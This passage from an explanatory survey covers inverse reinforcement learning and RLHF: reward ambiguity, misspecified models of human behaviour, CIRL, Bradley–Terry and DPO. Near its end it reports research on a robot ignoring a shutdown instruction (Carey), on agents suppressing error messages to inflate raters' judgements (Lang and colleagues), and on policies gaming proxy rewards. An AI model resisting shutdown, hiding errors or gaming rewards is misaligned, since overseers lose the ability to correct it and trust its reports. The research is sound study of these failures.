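The observer could now make route A go badly several times in a row. A driver with confirmation bias, who ignores bad mornings on a trusted route, keeps taking A, while an unbiased driver gives up on it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures distinguishes the two almost perfectly, provided the driver was already confident enough in the route. But the test does not help identify a driver who forgets half of the good mornings, because that driver notices a bad morning as readily as anyone else.

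This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Their policy π already includes how a person would respond to every such test, and any reward can still explain it. The intervention works because the observer considers only two kinds of user, which is an assumption about the planner.

### What if there is no reward to find?

Describing a person as a planner and a reward assumes that the person has a reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people instead construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, health or beauty. A preference ranks two options but doesn't include the reasons for the ranking, so a machine that learns only the ranking is unlikely to extend it to new options in ways the person would endorse.

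Sometimes a person may not be able to rank their options at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option and still not consider them equally good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that a fully rational person facing such a choice may first discard the options that are clearly worse, then pick among the rest by a secondary rule that is partly random. The choices look inconsistent, much like those of a noisily rational person, although the person made no mistake. A learner could misread them as evidence of a near tie. A small improvement to one option should break a tie, but it may not settle a choice between options that the person can't compare.

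*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and explains behaviour without any underlying reward. In this theory, people complete patterns they have learned from their society, and acting rationally is one of those patterns. The theory is presented as simpler because it needs one mechanism, whereas rational-choice theories need both a maximiser and a utility function for every context. It resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent pair, but is meant as a serious account of people. If the theory is right, inverse reinforcement learning can still summarise behaviour as a reward, but that reward would not be what produces the behaviour.

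Economists have had a similar dispute. Some behavioural economists try to "purify" preferences by removing the effects of error from people's choices. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises this approach for assuming that a rational agent sits inside each person, and rejects the idea that choices depend on context because of errors of reasoning. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that choices mix values with addiction, fashion and social pressure. Someone who puts work before family looks the same whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. To filter out the pressure, a researcher has to decide which influences are illegitimate, and the choices don't show which ones are. Edelman and colleagues start from doubts about preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann from a theorem about rewards, but both arrive at the need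 for a normative assumption.

Much of the research on aligning AI with human values doesn't address these questions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. They drew their sample from papers citing four influential works, including the main early papers on learning from human preferences, so the sample probably overstates how common this is in the field.

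The objection is weaker for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function can be adequate for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade time against comfort or quality against price. For broader decisions, they suggest modelling how a person evaluates the options by several values, weighs those values where possible, and then acts. This describes a person more fully, but it gives the learner more to infer from the same behaviour. They acknowledge that decisions alone might not be enough, and propose drawing on language models, which have learned from text how people use words such as "helpful" and "novel". A machine could use these models to learn what people generally mean by helpfulness, but it would still have to find out how much a particular person cares about it.

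## What happens when the assumed model of the person is wrong?

Every working method for inferring rewards assumes some model of behaviour, because behaviour alone isn't enough to separate a person's aims from their mistakes. No simple model describes a real person exactly, a problem called misspecification. It is more serious when small errors in the model cause large changes in the inferred reward.

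### A doughnut on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a woman, Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. If she wanted doughnuts all along, she should have gone to a branch of the shop nearer to where she started, but if she wanted the café, she failed to get there. A learner that allows only for random error has to treat part of her route as noise.

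Evans and colleagues add another possible explanation, hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. Suppose k is 1, the café is worth 20 to Alice and a doughnut is worth 10. When she sets out, the doughnut is five steps away and the café is eight, so the doughnut is worth 10/6 ≈ 1.7 and the café is worth 20/9 ≈ 2.2, and she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the café, still three steps away, is worth only 20/4 = 5, so she goes in. The usual discount factor γ can't produce this reversal, because getting five steps closer multiplies both values by the same number.

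Alice is "naive" because she doesn't foresee that the shop will tempt her. Beth, who has similar tastes, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A learner whose model leaves out temptation might infer that Beth enjoys walking.

The method computes a joint probability for a person's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise. For someone who ate doughnuts on two outings and went to the café on one, it gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. Three outings are little evidence, and 59% is not much better than even, but removing hyperbolic discounting from the model reversed the conclusion to a preference for doughnuts.

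Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people earlier outings that suggested a preference for the café, followed by routes like Alice's and Beth's. People rated highest the explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This supports the method as an account of how people interpret one another, a normative assumption of the kind discussed in the previous section.

### When more data makes the error worse

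More data narrows the range of plausible rewards even if the behavioural model is wrong, but the range then narrows around the wrong value.

Steinhardt and Evans (2017) simulated a procrastinator in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. One learner models her as optimal apart from random noise. Finishing early is slightly better than finishing late, so an optimal person would do the task on the first day or never. Each day of waiting therefore counts as evidence that she doesn't care about finishing. After six days, the learner assigns a probability close to 1 that finishing is worth less to her than the effort. When she finishes on the ninth day, it attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A second learner, which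 also allows for hyperbolic discounting, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

A wrong model of the person may not show up as poor predictions. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work, such as studying, to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers the person enjoys the work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner that infers the right goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it can easily score lower, so choosing by accuracy would favour the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans accept that the details of how someone studies might reveal the goal and so help the second learner predict better. But they warn that simple models have often predicted better than models of the underlying mechanism.

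The available records can make the problem worse. Internet logs may show a student reading course notes most evenings, but are much less likely to include the exam or the job that followed. A learner can also be wrong about what the person knows. If it assumes that someone who walked to a closed café knew it was closed, it may infer that they wanted a walk. If it assumes that someone remembers a password they keep forgetting, it may infer that they like resetting it.

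### Which errors can the standard models tolerate?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines a test for such errors. The learner has perfect data and picks a reward that explains it under the assumed model, but the person behaves according to a different model. The assumed model is robust to the error if the inferred reward is good enough whatever the true reward is. "Good enough" can mean that the inferred and true rewards have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies alike. The table shows what Skalse and Abate (2024) proved about the three standard models.

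| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any that leave the best actions the most frequent and every action possible | A wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus for varied actions |

The optimal model leaves no room for mistakes because it assumes the observed actions are exactly the best ones. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for some mistakes, but assumes that people choose better actions more often. Suppose the commuter who takes routes A, B and C on 70%, 20% and 10% of days really prefers C to B, but often takes B out of habit. The learner correctly infers that A is best but wrongly ranks B above C. A machine that can take any route will still choose A, but if roadworks close A, it will choose B, the commuter's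 least favourite.

Assuming the wrong noise level is harmless because it only multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number. Ignoring temptation is more damaging. If someone eats doughnuts more often than they go to the café they prefer, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will mistake their most frequent action for the best one.

### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the three models is robust to any error in the dynamics. The same is true of the discount factor, unless actions never affect the next state. In the worst case, a tiny error in either puts the inferred reward at a STARC distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one, on a scale where 1 means the opposite ranking.

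The proof uses the ambiguity described earlier. Suppose a driver's discount factor is 0.9, while the learner assumes 0.95 and will use the inferred reward with 0.95. Some pairs of rewards produce identical behaviour at 0.9 but rank policies in almost opposite orders at 0.95. Because the behaviour is the same for both rewards in such a pair, the learner infers the same reward in either case. The distance from that inferred reward to at least one of the pair must be at least half the distance between the two.

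A more ordinary error, assuming a slightly wrong discount factor, also grows with delay. Over 100 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces a reward to 37% of its value, and a factor of 0.98 to 13%. A learner that assumes one when the person uses the other misjudges the reward's present value by a factor of almost three.

The third result is about behaviour that differs slightly from the model's predictions, either because the model is slightly wrong or because the learner estimated the behaviour from a sample. A small difference is harmless only if very different rewards always lead to clearly different behaviour. No model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can guarantee that. For example, of two Boltzmann-rational drivers with a noise scale of 1, one might value route A at 0.01 more than route B and the other at 0.01 less. The first takes A on 50.25% of mornings and the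 second on 49.75%. Their preferences are opposite, but even after observing each driver for 10,000 mornings, the difference between these percentages is no larger than the standard error of either estimate.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that people are unlikely to be this indifferent. But requiring every reward function to have some minimum size doesn't remove the problem. We can add the same large potential-shaping term to both drivers' rewards. The two rewards then meet the requirement, remain almost identical, and still rank policies in opposite orders.

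Knowing more about the true reward doesn't by itself help with wrong dynamics or discount factors, because for every true reward there is a misleading one that fits the behaviour equally well. The learner also has to exclude the misleading rewards, and making the reward depend only on the state and action may not exclude enough of them. A learner that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational can use wrong dynamics and still rank all policies correctly only if, for every reward that remains, the wrong dynamics change the predicted behaviour in the same way as a different noise level would.

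### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked the same question about rewards described by parameters θ. They measured the behavioural model's error as the KL divergence of the person's real behaviour from the assumed behaviour.

Their first result is also negative. For any assumed model, any set of recorded continuous actions and any permitted model error, however small, they construct a person for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error in θ of more than half the largest possible. This person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except for narrow spikes of extra probability at the recorded actions. For example, a steering angle of 3.217 degrees might be very likely, while 3.218 is no likelier than the model predicts. Hong and colleagues consider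 such a person unrealistic.

They then ruled out such cases with an assumption called strong log-concavity. As θ varies, the log-probability of each action must curve downwards by at least some amount c everywhere, so that it has a single peak and no flat stretches. Loosely, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must not make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues prove that, on average over datasets,

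squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × KL divergence.

Suppose a driver chooses between routes A and B, and θ is the reward of A minus the reward of B. Given the true θ, the model predicts that the driver takes A on 70% of mornings, but a constant effect of habit raises the real figure to 75%. The KL divergence is then about 0.006. If the real and assumed probabilities stay between 10% and 90% for every θ under consideration, c is 0.09, and the bound allows an error of up to 0.37 in θ. With plenty of data, the actual error is ln(0.75/0.25) − ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.25.

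The guarantee weakens as choices become more predictable. If the probabilities can reach 99.9%, c falls to 0.001 and the bound on the squared error becomes 90 times looser. This fits Skalse and Abate's finding that the optimal model, which has no noise, tolerates no errors.

Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence that results from a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. The bound goes to zero as the error does, but it can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards between -1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound is 500.

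Their experiments were more encouraging, because in each one small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. In three small grid worlds, the simulated people were short-sighted or underestimated how often a move would go astray, and the unknown was the value of reaching a goal. In the game Lunar Lander, the unknown was the position of the landing pad.

Hong and colleagues also had ten people play Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues cloned the players' behaviour and mixed it in increasing proportions into a model of a near-optimal player. The error in the inferred position fell as the share of human behaviour rose. However, the test had only one unknown number, and the improved model included a copy of the behaviour it was used to explain. An engineer who is still trying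 to work out how people behave would not have that copy.

### How the two sets of results fit together

The main difference is in which rewards the learner considers. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one θ, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any function of the state, action and next state. Potential shaping can then change the reward without changing the behaviour, so the log-probabilities are flat in some directions. This makes c zero, and Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't apply. The rewards behind Skalse and Abate's results on dynamics and discounting differ in exactly these directions.

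They also measure error differently. The two nearly indifferent drivers' values of θ differ by only 0.02, which is a small error by Hong and colleagues' measure, but the STARC distance between their rewards is 1. Which measure matters depends on how the learned reward is used. Either driver loses only 0.01 a day by taking the wrong route, so the mistake is trivial until the machine moves to an environment that magnifies it. Hong and colleagues measure θ because some environments can magnify any disagreement between two rewards, which makes a general bound on performance impossible.

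Better behavioural models should therefore help most when engineers can list a few relevant features and the data cover all of them. Villin and colleagues give a similar guarantee for rewards built from known features, in which a misspecified expert adds an error proportional to how far the expert's behaviour falls short of optimal. A neural network that can represent almost any reward has no such guarantee. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically wrong reward without noticing.

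### Learning how people fall short

One remedy is to learn the person's biases from data instead of assuming them. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person planned, assuming the person had the same biases in many similar tasks. To separate planning from reward, they also had to assume either that the rewards were known in some tasks or that the person was close to optimal. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with an approximate neural one.

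According to Hong and colleagues, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a learner that knows how a person is irrational can sometimes infer the reward better than it could from an optimal person. An irrational person's choices can reveal differences in reward that an optimal person's choices would not, as noisy choices do in the Boltzmann-rational model.

Other methods assume that the person is imperfect in a particular way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* treats the person as still learning the task. To find the best actions, the observer simply guesses that the last action the person took in each state is the best one. The total loss from following these guesses is at most the person's own regret plus one unit per state. If the observer assumes only that the person's regret shrinks, they can learn nothing beyond the best action, because someone who quickly settles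 on the best route never shows how bad the others are. To estimate the rewards as well, the observer must assume that the person approaches Boltzmann-rational behaviour, and must know the noise level and, in the simplest case, the sum of the rewards.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models people as looking further ahead in some situations than in others. It extends AIRL, the adversarial method described earlier, by training several policies on one shared reward. Each policy counts rewards over a different number of future steps, which were 2, 3, 5 and 10 in a street-crossing game. A second model then learns how to mix the policies in each situation. On episodes not used in training, accuracy in predicting people's actions rose from 54.9% to 64.7% in the street-crossing game and from 62.9% to 71.8%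 in a driving game. The shared reward was consistent with the one that standard AIRL learned, so the better predictions are not evidence that the more realistic model gave a more accurate account of what people wanted.

### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

A robot can find out where its evidence is weak and ask the person, instead of modelling every human failing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to carry coffee past a laptop. The person keeps the cup upright every time, but the distance to the laptop varies. The distance may vary because they don't care about the laptop, or because they were concentrating on the cup.

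In one model, the probability of a movement depends on β × θ for each feature, where θ is how much the person values the feature and β is how much attention they paid to it. The robot can infer only the product from the demonstrations, so a product near zero could mean that the person didn't care about the feature or that they didn't pay attention to it. The robot looks for relevant features that vary more than they would if the person had been controlling them. It then says which ones it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this method recovered the reward significantly better than asking at random or just collecting more demonstrations.

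The same group's *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two movements, which take less effort for a person who has already struggled to show the task. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards its estimates for neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Its questions then focus on the neglected features. In simulations with few questions, this beat a standard method for choosing questions by up to 30.8%. In a user study, telling people which features to pay attention to helped further.

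Both methods start from a list of possible features, and a language model helps decide which are relevant. The robot can't ask about something that isn't on the list. The second method also assumes that people who are told to compare distances to the laptop will ignore everything else. If they still consider how the cup is tilted, the robot will misread some of their answers.

Choosing more informative decisions to observe can also help. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no choices made under uncertainty. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 30%. At 30%, taking the umbrella and leaving it are equally good, so getting wet must be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 times, as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. If every forecast were 0% or 100%, the choices would reveal nothing about this trade-off. With sufficiently uncertain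 decisions, an observer can identify the trade-off exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally. But the paper covers single decisions, not the long plans that misled Steinhardt and Evans's learner.

### Machines that stay uncertain

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed two methods in which the machine remains uncertain about the reward and takes that uncertainty into account when it acts. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats a reward function written by an engineer as evidence about the true reward. The method assumes that the written function leads to good behaviour in the environments the engineer had in mind, but may be wrong elsewhere.

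Suppose an engineer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the robot later comes across lava. The written reward doesn't mention lava, so a robot that took it literally would drive across. Inverse reward design instead considers many possible true rewards, and weights each one according to how well the behaviour produced by the written reward would score under it in the original environment. That environment had no lava, so rewards that make lava disastrous fit as well as those that make it harmless. A robot that plans for the worse possibilities goes around the lava, as the simulated robots did. The same caution would make a robot avoid a new surface that was safe.

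*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats the person and the robot as partners in a game. Both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, which only the person knows. The person therefore has a reason to teach the robot, and the robot has a reason to learn the reward function before committing to a course of action.

In one of the paper's examples, a person first makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, but the robot would then infer a preference for staples and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 ≈ 46.9. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign of near-indifference, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would miss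 this signal because it assumes that the person is simply doing the task well.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best joint strategy reduces to a planning problem for one decision maker with incomplete information, which is well studied but often very hard to solve. In grid-world experiments, robots learned better rewards from demonstrations chosen to teach than from demonstrations that only maximised the person's own reward.

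The game still needs a model of the person's behaviour, because the best joint strategy assumes that the person knows their own reward and teaches in the way the robot expects. If the person makes two staples without thinking about the robot, the robot may infer more from the choice than it should. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that errors in the robot's model of the reward can be more serious. A robot that is uncertain about the reward normally has a reason to obey an instruction to shut down, because the instruction is evidence that its plan is bad. But if an engineer has mistakenly excluded the true reward from the possibilities the robot considers, the robot may become confident in a wrong one and ignore the instruction.

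## Which of these difficulties carry over to RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a pretrained language model into a chatbot, uses both methods. Developers first train the model to imitate example answers, which is behaviour cloning. They then infer a reward function from people's choices between answers and train the model to score highly on it. Inferring the reward function is inverse reinforcement learning with comparisons in place of demonstrations, so it also depends on an assumption about how people choose.

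### The InstructGPT pattern

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for chatbots. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. The team trained a reward model to predict which answer in each pair the contractors preferred.
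3. The team trained the fine-tuned model with PPO on 31,000 prompts. The reward was the reward model's score, minus a KL penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model.

In the cloning stage, as with robots, prediction error was a poor guide to performance. Error on held-out examples began to rise after one pass through the data, but people's ratings kept improving, so the team trained for 16 passes.

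Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Cloning alone produced part of the improvement, and training against the reward model added more.

Current pipelines keep this order but rely much less on people. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's engineers fine-tuned on answers written by other models, such as Kimi K3. They then trained the larger model with verifiers and reward models in the same stage, scoring each answer with whichever suited the task. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the usual reward model, which outputs a single number. Instead, the policy itself judges answers against written criteria, which it learned to do from a small set of human annotations.

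DeepSeek's developers also had to merge more than ten specialist models into one. They had the merged model generate its own answers and trained it to match the specialists' token probabilities on those answers. This is close to DAgger, with experts that are always available.

Other pipelines still use human preferences. The reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) learned partly from public datasets of them. Given two answers, it predicts a helpfulness score for each and which one people would prefer.

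### From Boltzmann rationality to Bradley–Terry

If a Boltzmann-rational person with noise scale σ has only two options, A and B, the probability of choosing A is

exp(r(A) / σ) / (exp(r(A) / σ) + exp(r(B) / σ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / σ)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rank things from paired comparisons. With σ = 1, the commuter's rewards were 0 for route A, −1.25 for B and −1.95 for C. Since exp(1.25) is 3.5, the commuter should prefer A to B with probability 3.5 / 4.5, or about 78%. By the same calculation, the commuter should prefer B to C 67% of the time and A to C 88% of the time.

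Zeng and colleagues derive the same formula from the economists' account of the commuter, in which the commuter always picks the option that is best at that moment. The derivation works if the random influences on the options are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve.

To train the reward model, the developer minimises the average of −log P(preferred answer). If the model gives A a 78% chance of winning, the loss is 0.25 when the rater picks A and 1.50 when the rater picks B. Fitting a reward to demonstrations required a sum over every possible answer, but the denominator of P(preferred answer) has only two terms, which is a large practical advantage for language models.

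### One formula for many kinds of evidence

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats demonstrations, comparisons and several other kinds of feedback as Boltzmann-rational choices. The learner has to specify which options the person had and what each option means in terms of the robot's behaviour.

| Evidence | Options | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The chosen one has the higher reward |
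| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The one shown has a higher reward than the rest |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent by this push, is better than if bent by another |
| Switching off | Switch the robot off or leave it running | Stopping now is better than carrying on |

In one example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, the choice can show that the robot should avoid the rug, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration can show both, because the person could have gone somewhere else.

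But a learner has to guess which options a demonstrator considered. Suppose a commuter has never heard of route B and takes A seven days out of eight. A learner that assumes the commuter knew about B will conclude that B is terrible. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic. Comparisons avoid this problem because the rater sees both options.

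### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the same inference without training a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) substitutes a policy's implicit reward, β log(π / π₀) plus a constant for each prompt, into the Bradley–Terry formula. The constant cancels because both answers have the same prompt, so the developer can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. In the example of the student's late assignment, fine-tuning multiplied the probability of a polite apology by 4 and that of a curt excuse by 0.3. With β = 1, these changes imply that people prefer the apology with probability 4 / 4.3, or 93%. If the raters preferred it less often, DPO would shift some probability back towards the excuse. DPO still assumes that people choose as Bradley–Terry predicts, so any error in that assumption also affects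 DPO.

### What do comparisons settle?

Even perfect demonstrations left two ambiguities in the reward, potential shaping and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons can remove both.

On the damp road, for example, demonstrations couldn't distinguish the stopping reward (1 for a stop, 0 for a slide) from the sliding reward (0 for a stop, 9 for a slide). We can instead show the driver a recording of a stop and one of a slide, and ask which is better. With σ = 1, the driver picks the stop 73% of the time under the stopping reward and almost never under the sliding reward.

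The table shows what stays undetermined even with unlimited data if people are Boltzmann-rational with a known noise scale. The last row covers chatbots, by the same reasoning.

| Evidence | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Only rewards for transitions that can't happen |
| Comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping that treats all starting states alike, and rewards for transitions that can't be reached |
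| Comparisons of answers to the same prompt | A constant for each prompt, and how the score divides among tokens |

As with demonstrations, noise makes comparisons more informative. If a commuter always prefers A to B and B to C, we learn the order of the rewards but not the gaps between them, so we can't tell whether B is better than a coin toss between A and C. With the rewards above, the coin toss is better, since it is worth −0.98 on average and B is worth −1.25. If B were worth −0.1, the order would be the same, but B would be better than the coin toss. The gaps also matter for language models, because the KL penalty makes the best policy a mixture of answers weighted by the size of their rewards.

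As with implicit rewards, the free constant for each prompt is harmless in training but makes scores for different prompts impossible to compare. A company that withholds every answer scoring below zero might block a good condolence letter and release a bad proof, because no rater ever compared a letter with a proof. Ouyang and colleagues shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that the example answers averaged zero, but this fixed one constant for the whole model, not one for each prompt. Zeng and colleagues note that knowing the reward of one reference answer makes the solution unique, which is how the economists' anchor works.

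### When the policy leaves the judged answers behind

These theorems assume that people have compared everything, but real raters see only a small sample of answers, mostly from an early version of the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the consequence as a generalisation gap. The reward model learns from one distribution of answers, and training then produces another, which may include styles, lengths or loopholes rare in the data.

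This differs from the transfer problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a changed road could make an inferred reward misleading even with unlimited data. The dynamics never change within a single answer, but the reward model must still extrapolate to answers nobody judged. The transfer problem returns when the language model starts to use tools or deal with users who respond differently from those in training.

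Training also favours answers whose scores are too high. The best policy is proportional to π₀ × exp(r / β), so an error of δ in an answer's score multiplies its odds against other answers by exp(δ / β). With β = 0.1, an answer whose score is 0.5 too high becomes about 150 times as likely relative to the others as it should be. A stronger KL penalty (larger β) reduces this effect, but also limits what the model can learn from the correct scores.

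*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes experiments in which a large reward model stood in for people. As a policy was trained against a smaller reward model, its scores from that model kept rising even after its scores from the large model had begun to fall. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The paper proposes continually updating the reward model as the policy changes, using information from inside the policy.

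*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured an extreme case on legal questions. The proxy reward scored surface features of the answers, mainly their length. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a reward for correctness stayed near zero. But the researchers designed this proxy themselves, so the experiment shows how training exploits a bad reward, not how bad the rewards learned from people usually are.

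Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons may not reveal the problem if those comparisons come from the same source as the training data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained strong reward models on preference labels from weaker models. The strong models could look successful on their training dataset but fail on others. Keeping their internal representations close to those of the pretrained model improved transfer.

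### Judging decisions or judging results

The Bradley–Terry formula requires a number for each option. When raters compare short clips from a longer task, most methods use the partial return, which is the reward collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead judge clips by regret, meaning how far each clip departs from the best course of action.

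Knox and colleagues give an example that compares two driving clips. In the first, a car is heading for a brick wall at high speed, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second.

Two commuters are each ten minutes into what should be a 30-minute drive, and each minute gives a reward of −0.25. One has 20 minutes left, and the other went the wrong way and has 40 left. Both have a partial return of −2.5, so the usual model predicts that people's preferences between clips of those ten minutes will split evenly. The first commuter's regret is 0 and the second's is 20 × 0.25 = 5, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 99% of the time.

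Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a grid world. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the partial return model did, and the rewards learned with it tended to produce policies better aligned with what people wanted. They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward. Comparisons based on partial return may not identify such a reward if raters never make mistakes, if episodes can vary in length, or if each clip lasts only one step.

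The condition about length is consistent with Skalse and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem allows comparisons between clips of different lengths, while Knox and colleagues' clips are all equally long. If the two clips in every pair are equally long, adding 2 to the reward for each minute changes no comparison. But it turns a reward of −1 a minute into +1, so the best policy is never to arrive.

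If people judge by regret, comparisons also lose some of their apparent advantage. The stop and the slide on the damp road both followed the same decision to brake, so they have the same regret. A person who judges decisions and ignores luck would pick each recording half the time, and those choices still wouldn't distinguish the two rewards. Whether comparisons settle this ambiguity therefore depends on how people interpret the question.

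*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that if people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by partial return, the learned function estimates the advantage, not the reward. The advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the others, so a program that takes the highest-scoring action would behave well. But the scores include the consequences of each action in the original environment, so they may be wrong in a new one.

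This difficulty mostly doesn't arise in ordinary chatbot training. The regret and partial-return models of preference give the same probabilities when two answers start from the same prompt, involve no outside randomness and are complete. The difference matters for agents, where a rater might compare two half-finished attempts at repairing a program.

One response is to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit a chosen model without changing what they wanted. Showing people the regret or partial return of each clip worked well, but it requires already knowing the reward. Training people to apply either the regret or the partial return model also worked, but in a follow-up test on a new task, people trained in one of the models didn't follow it at all. Hatgis-Kessell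 and colleagues suspect that applying it was too tiring. Rewording the question had significant effects only in some cases.

### Judging what the rater can't see

Raters may also see only part of what happened, a case Leon Lang and colleagues analysed in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). Suppose an agent has to install a program, and the rater sees only the log. In the rater's experience, the installation has succeeded 90% of the time when the log was clean and 30% of the time when it contained an error message. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the rater values a clean log at 0.9 and a log with an error message at 0.3. An agent that fails can then gain 0.6 by suppressing the error message.

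Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which an agent gives up some real performance to make its work look better, for instance by spending effort on a detailed log. They prove that if what the rater sees is a fixed function of what happened, and RLHF ignores that this view is incomplete, then any failure to find the best policy involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The rater in this analysis reasons correctly from the evidence, so more careful raters wouldn't help. A learner given information about what the rater saw and believed can sometimes correct for the incomplete view, but in other cases several rewards still fit the rater's feedback.

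### Whose choices?

RLHF usually fits a single Bradley–Terry model to all raters' comparisons, as if they came from one person. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. Their combined comparisons look the same as if everyone slightly preferred short answers, so the model fits a reward gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. With β = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of a short answer by about 58, and the minority hardly ever gets a long one.

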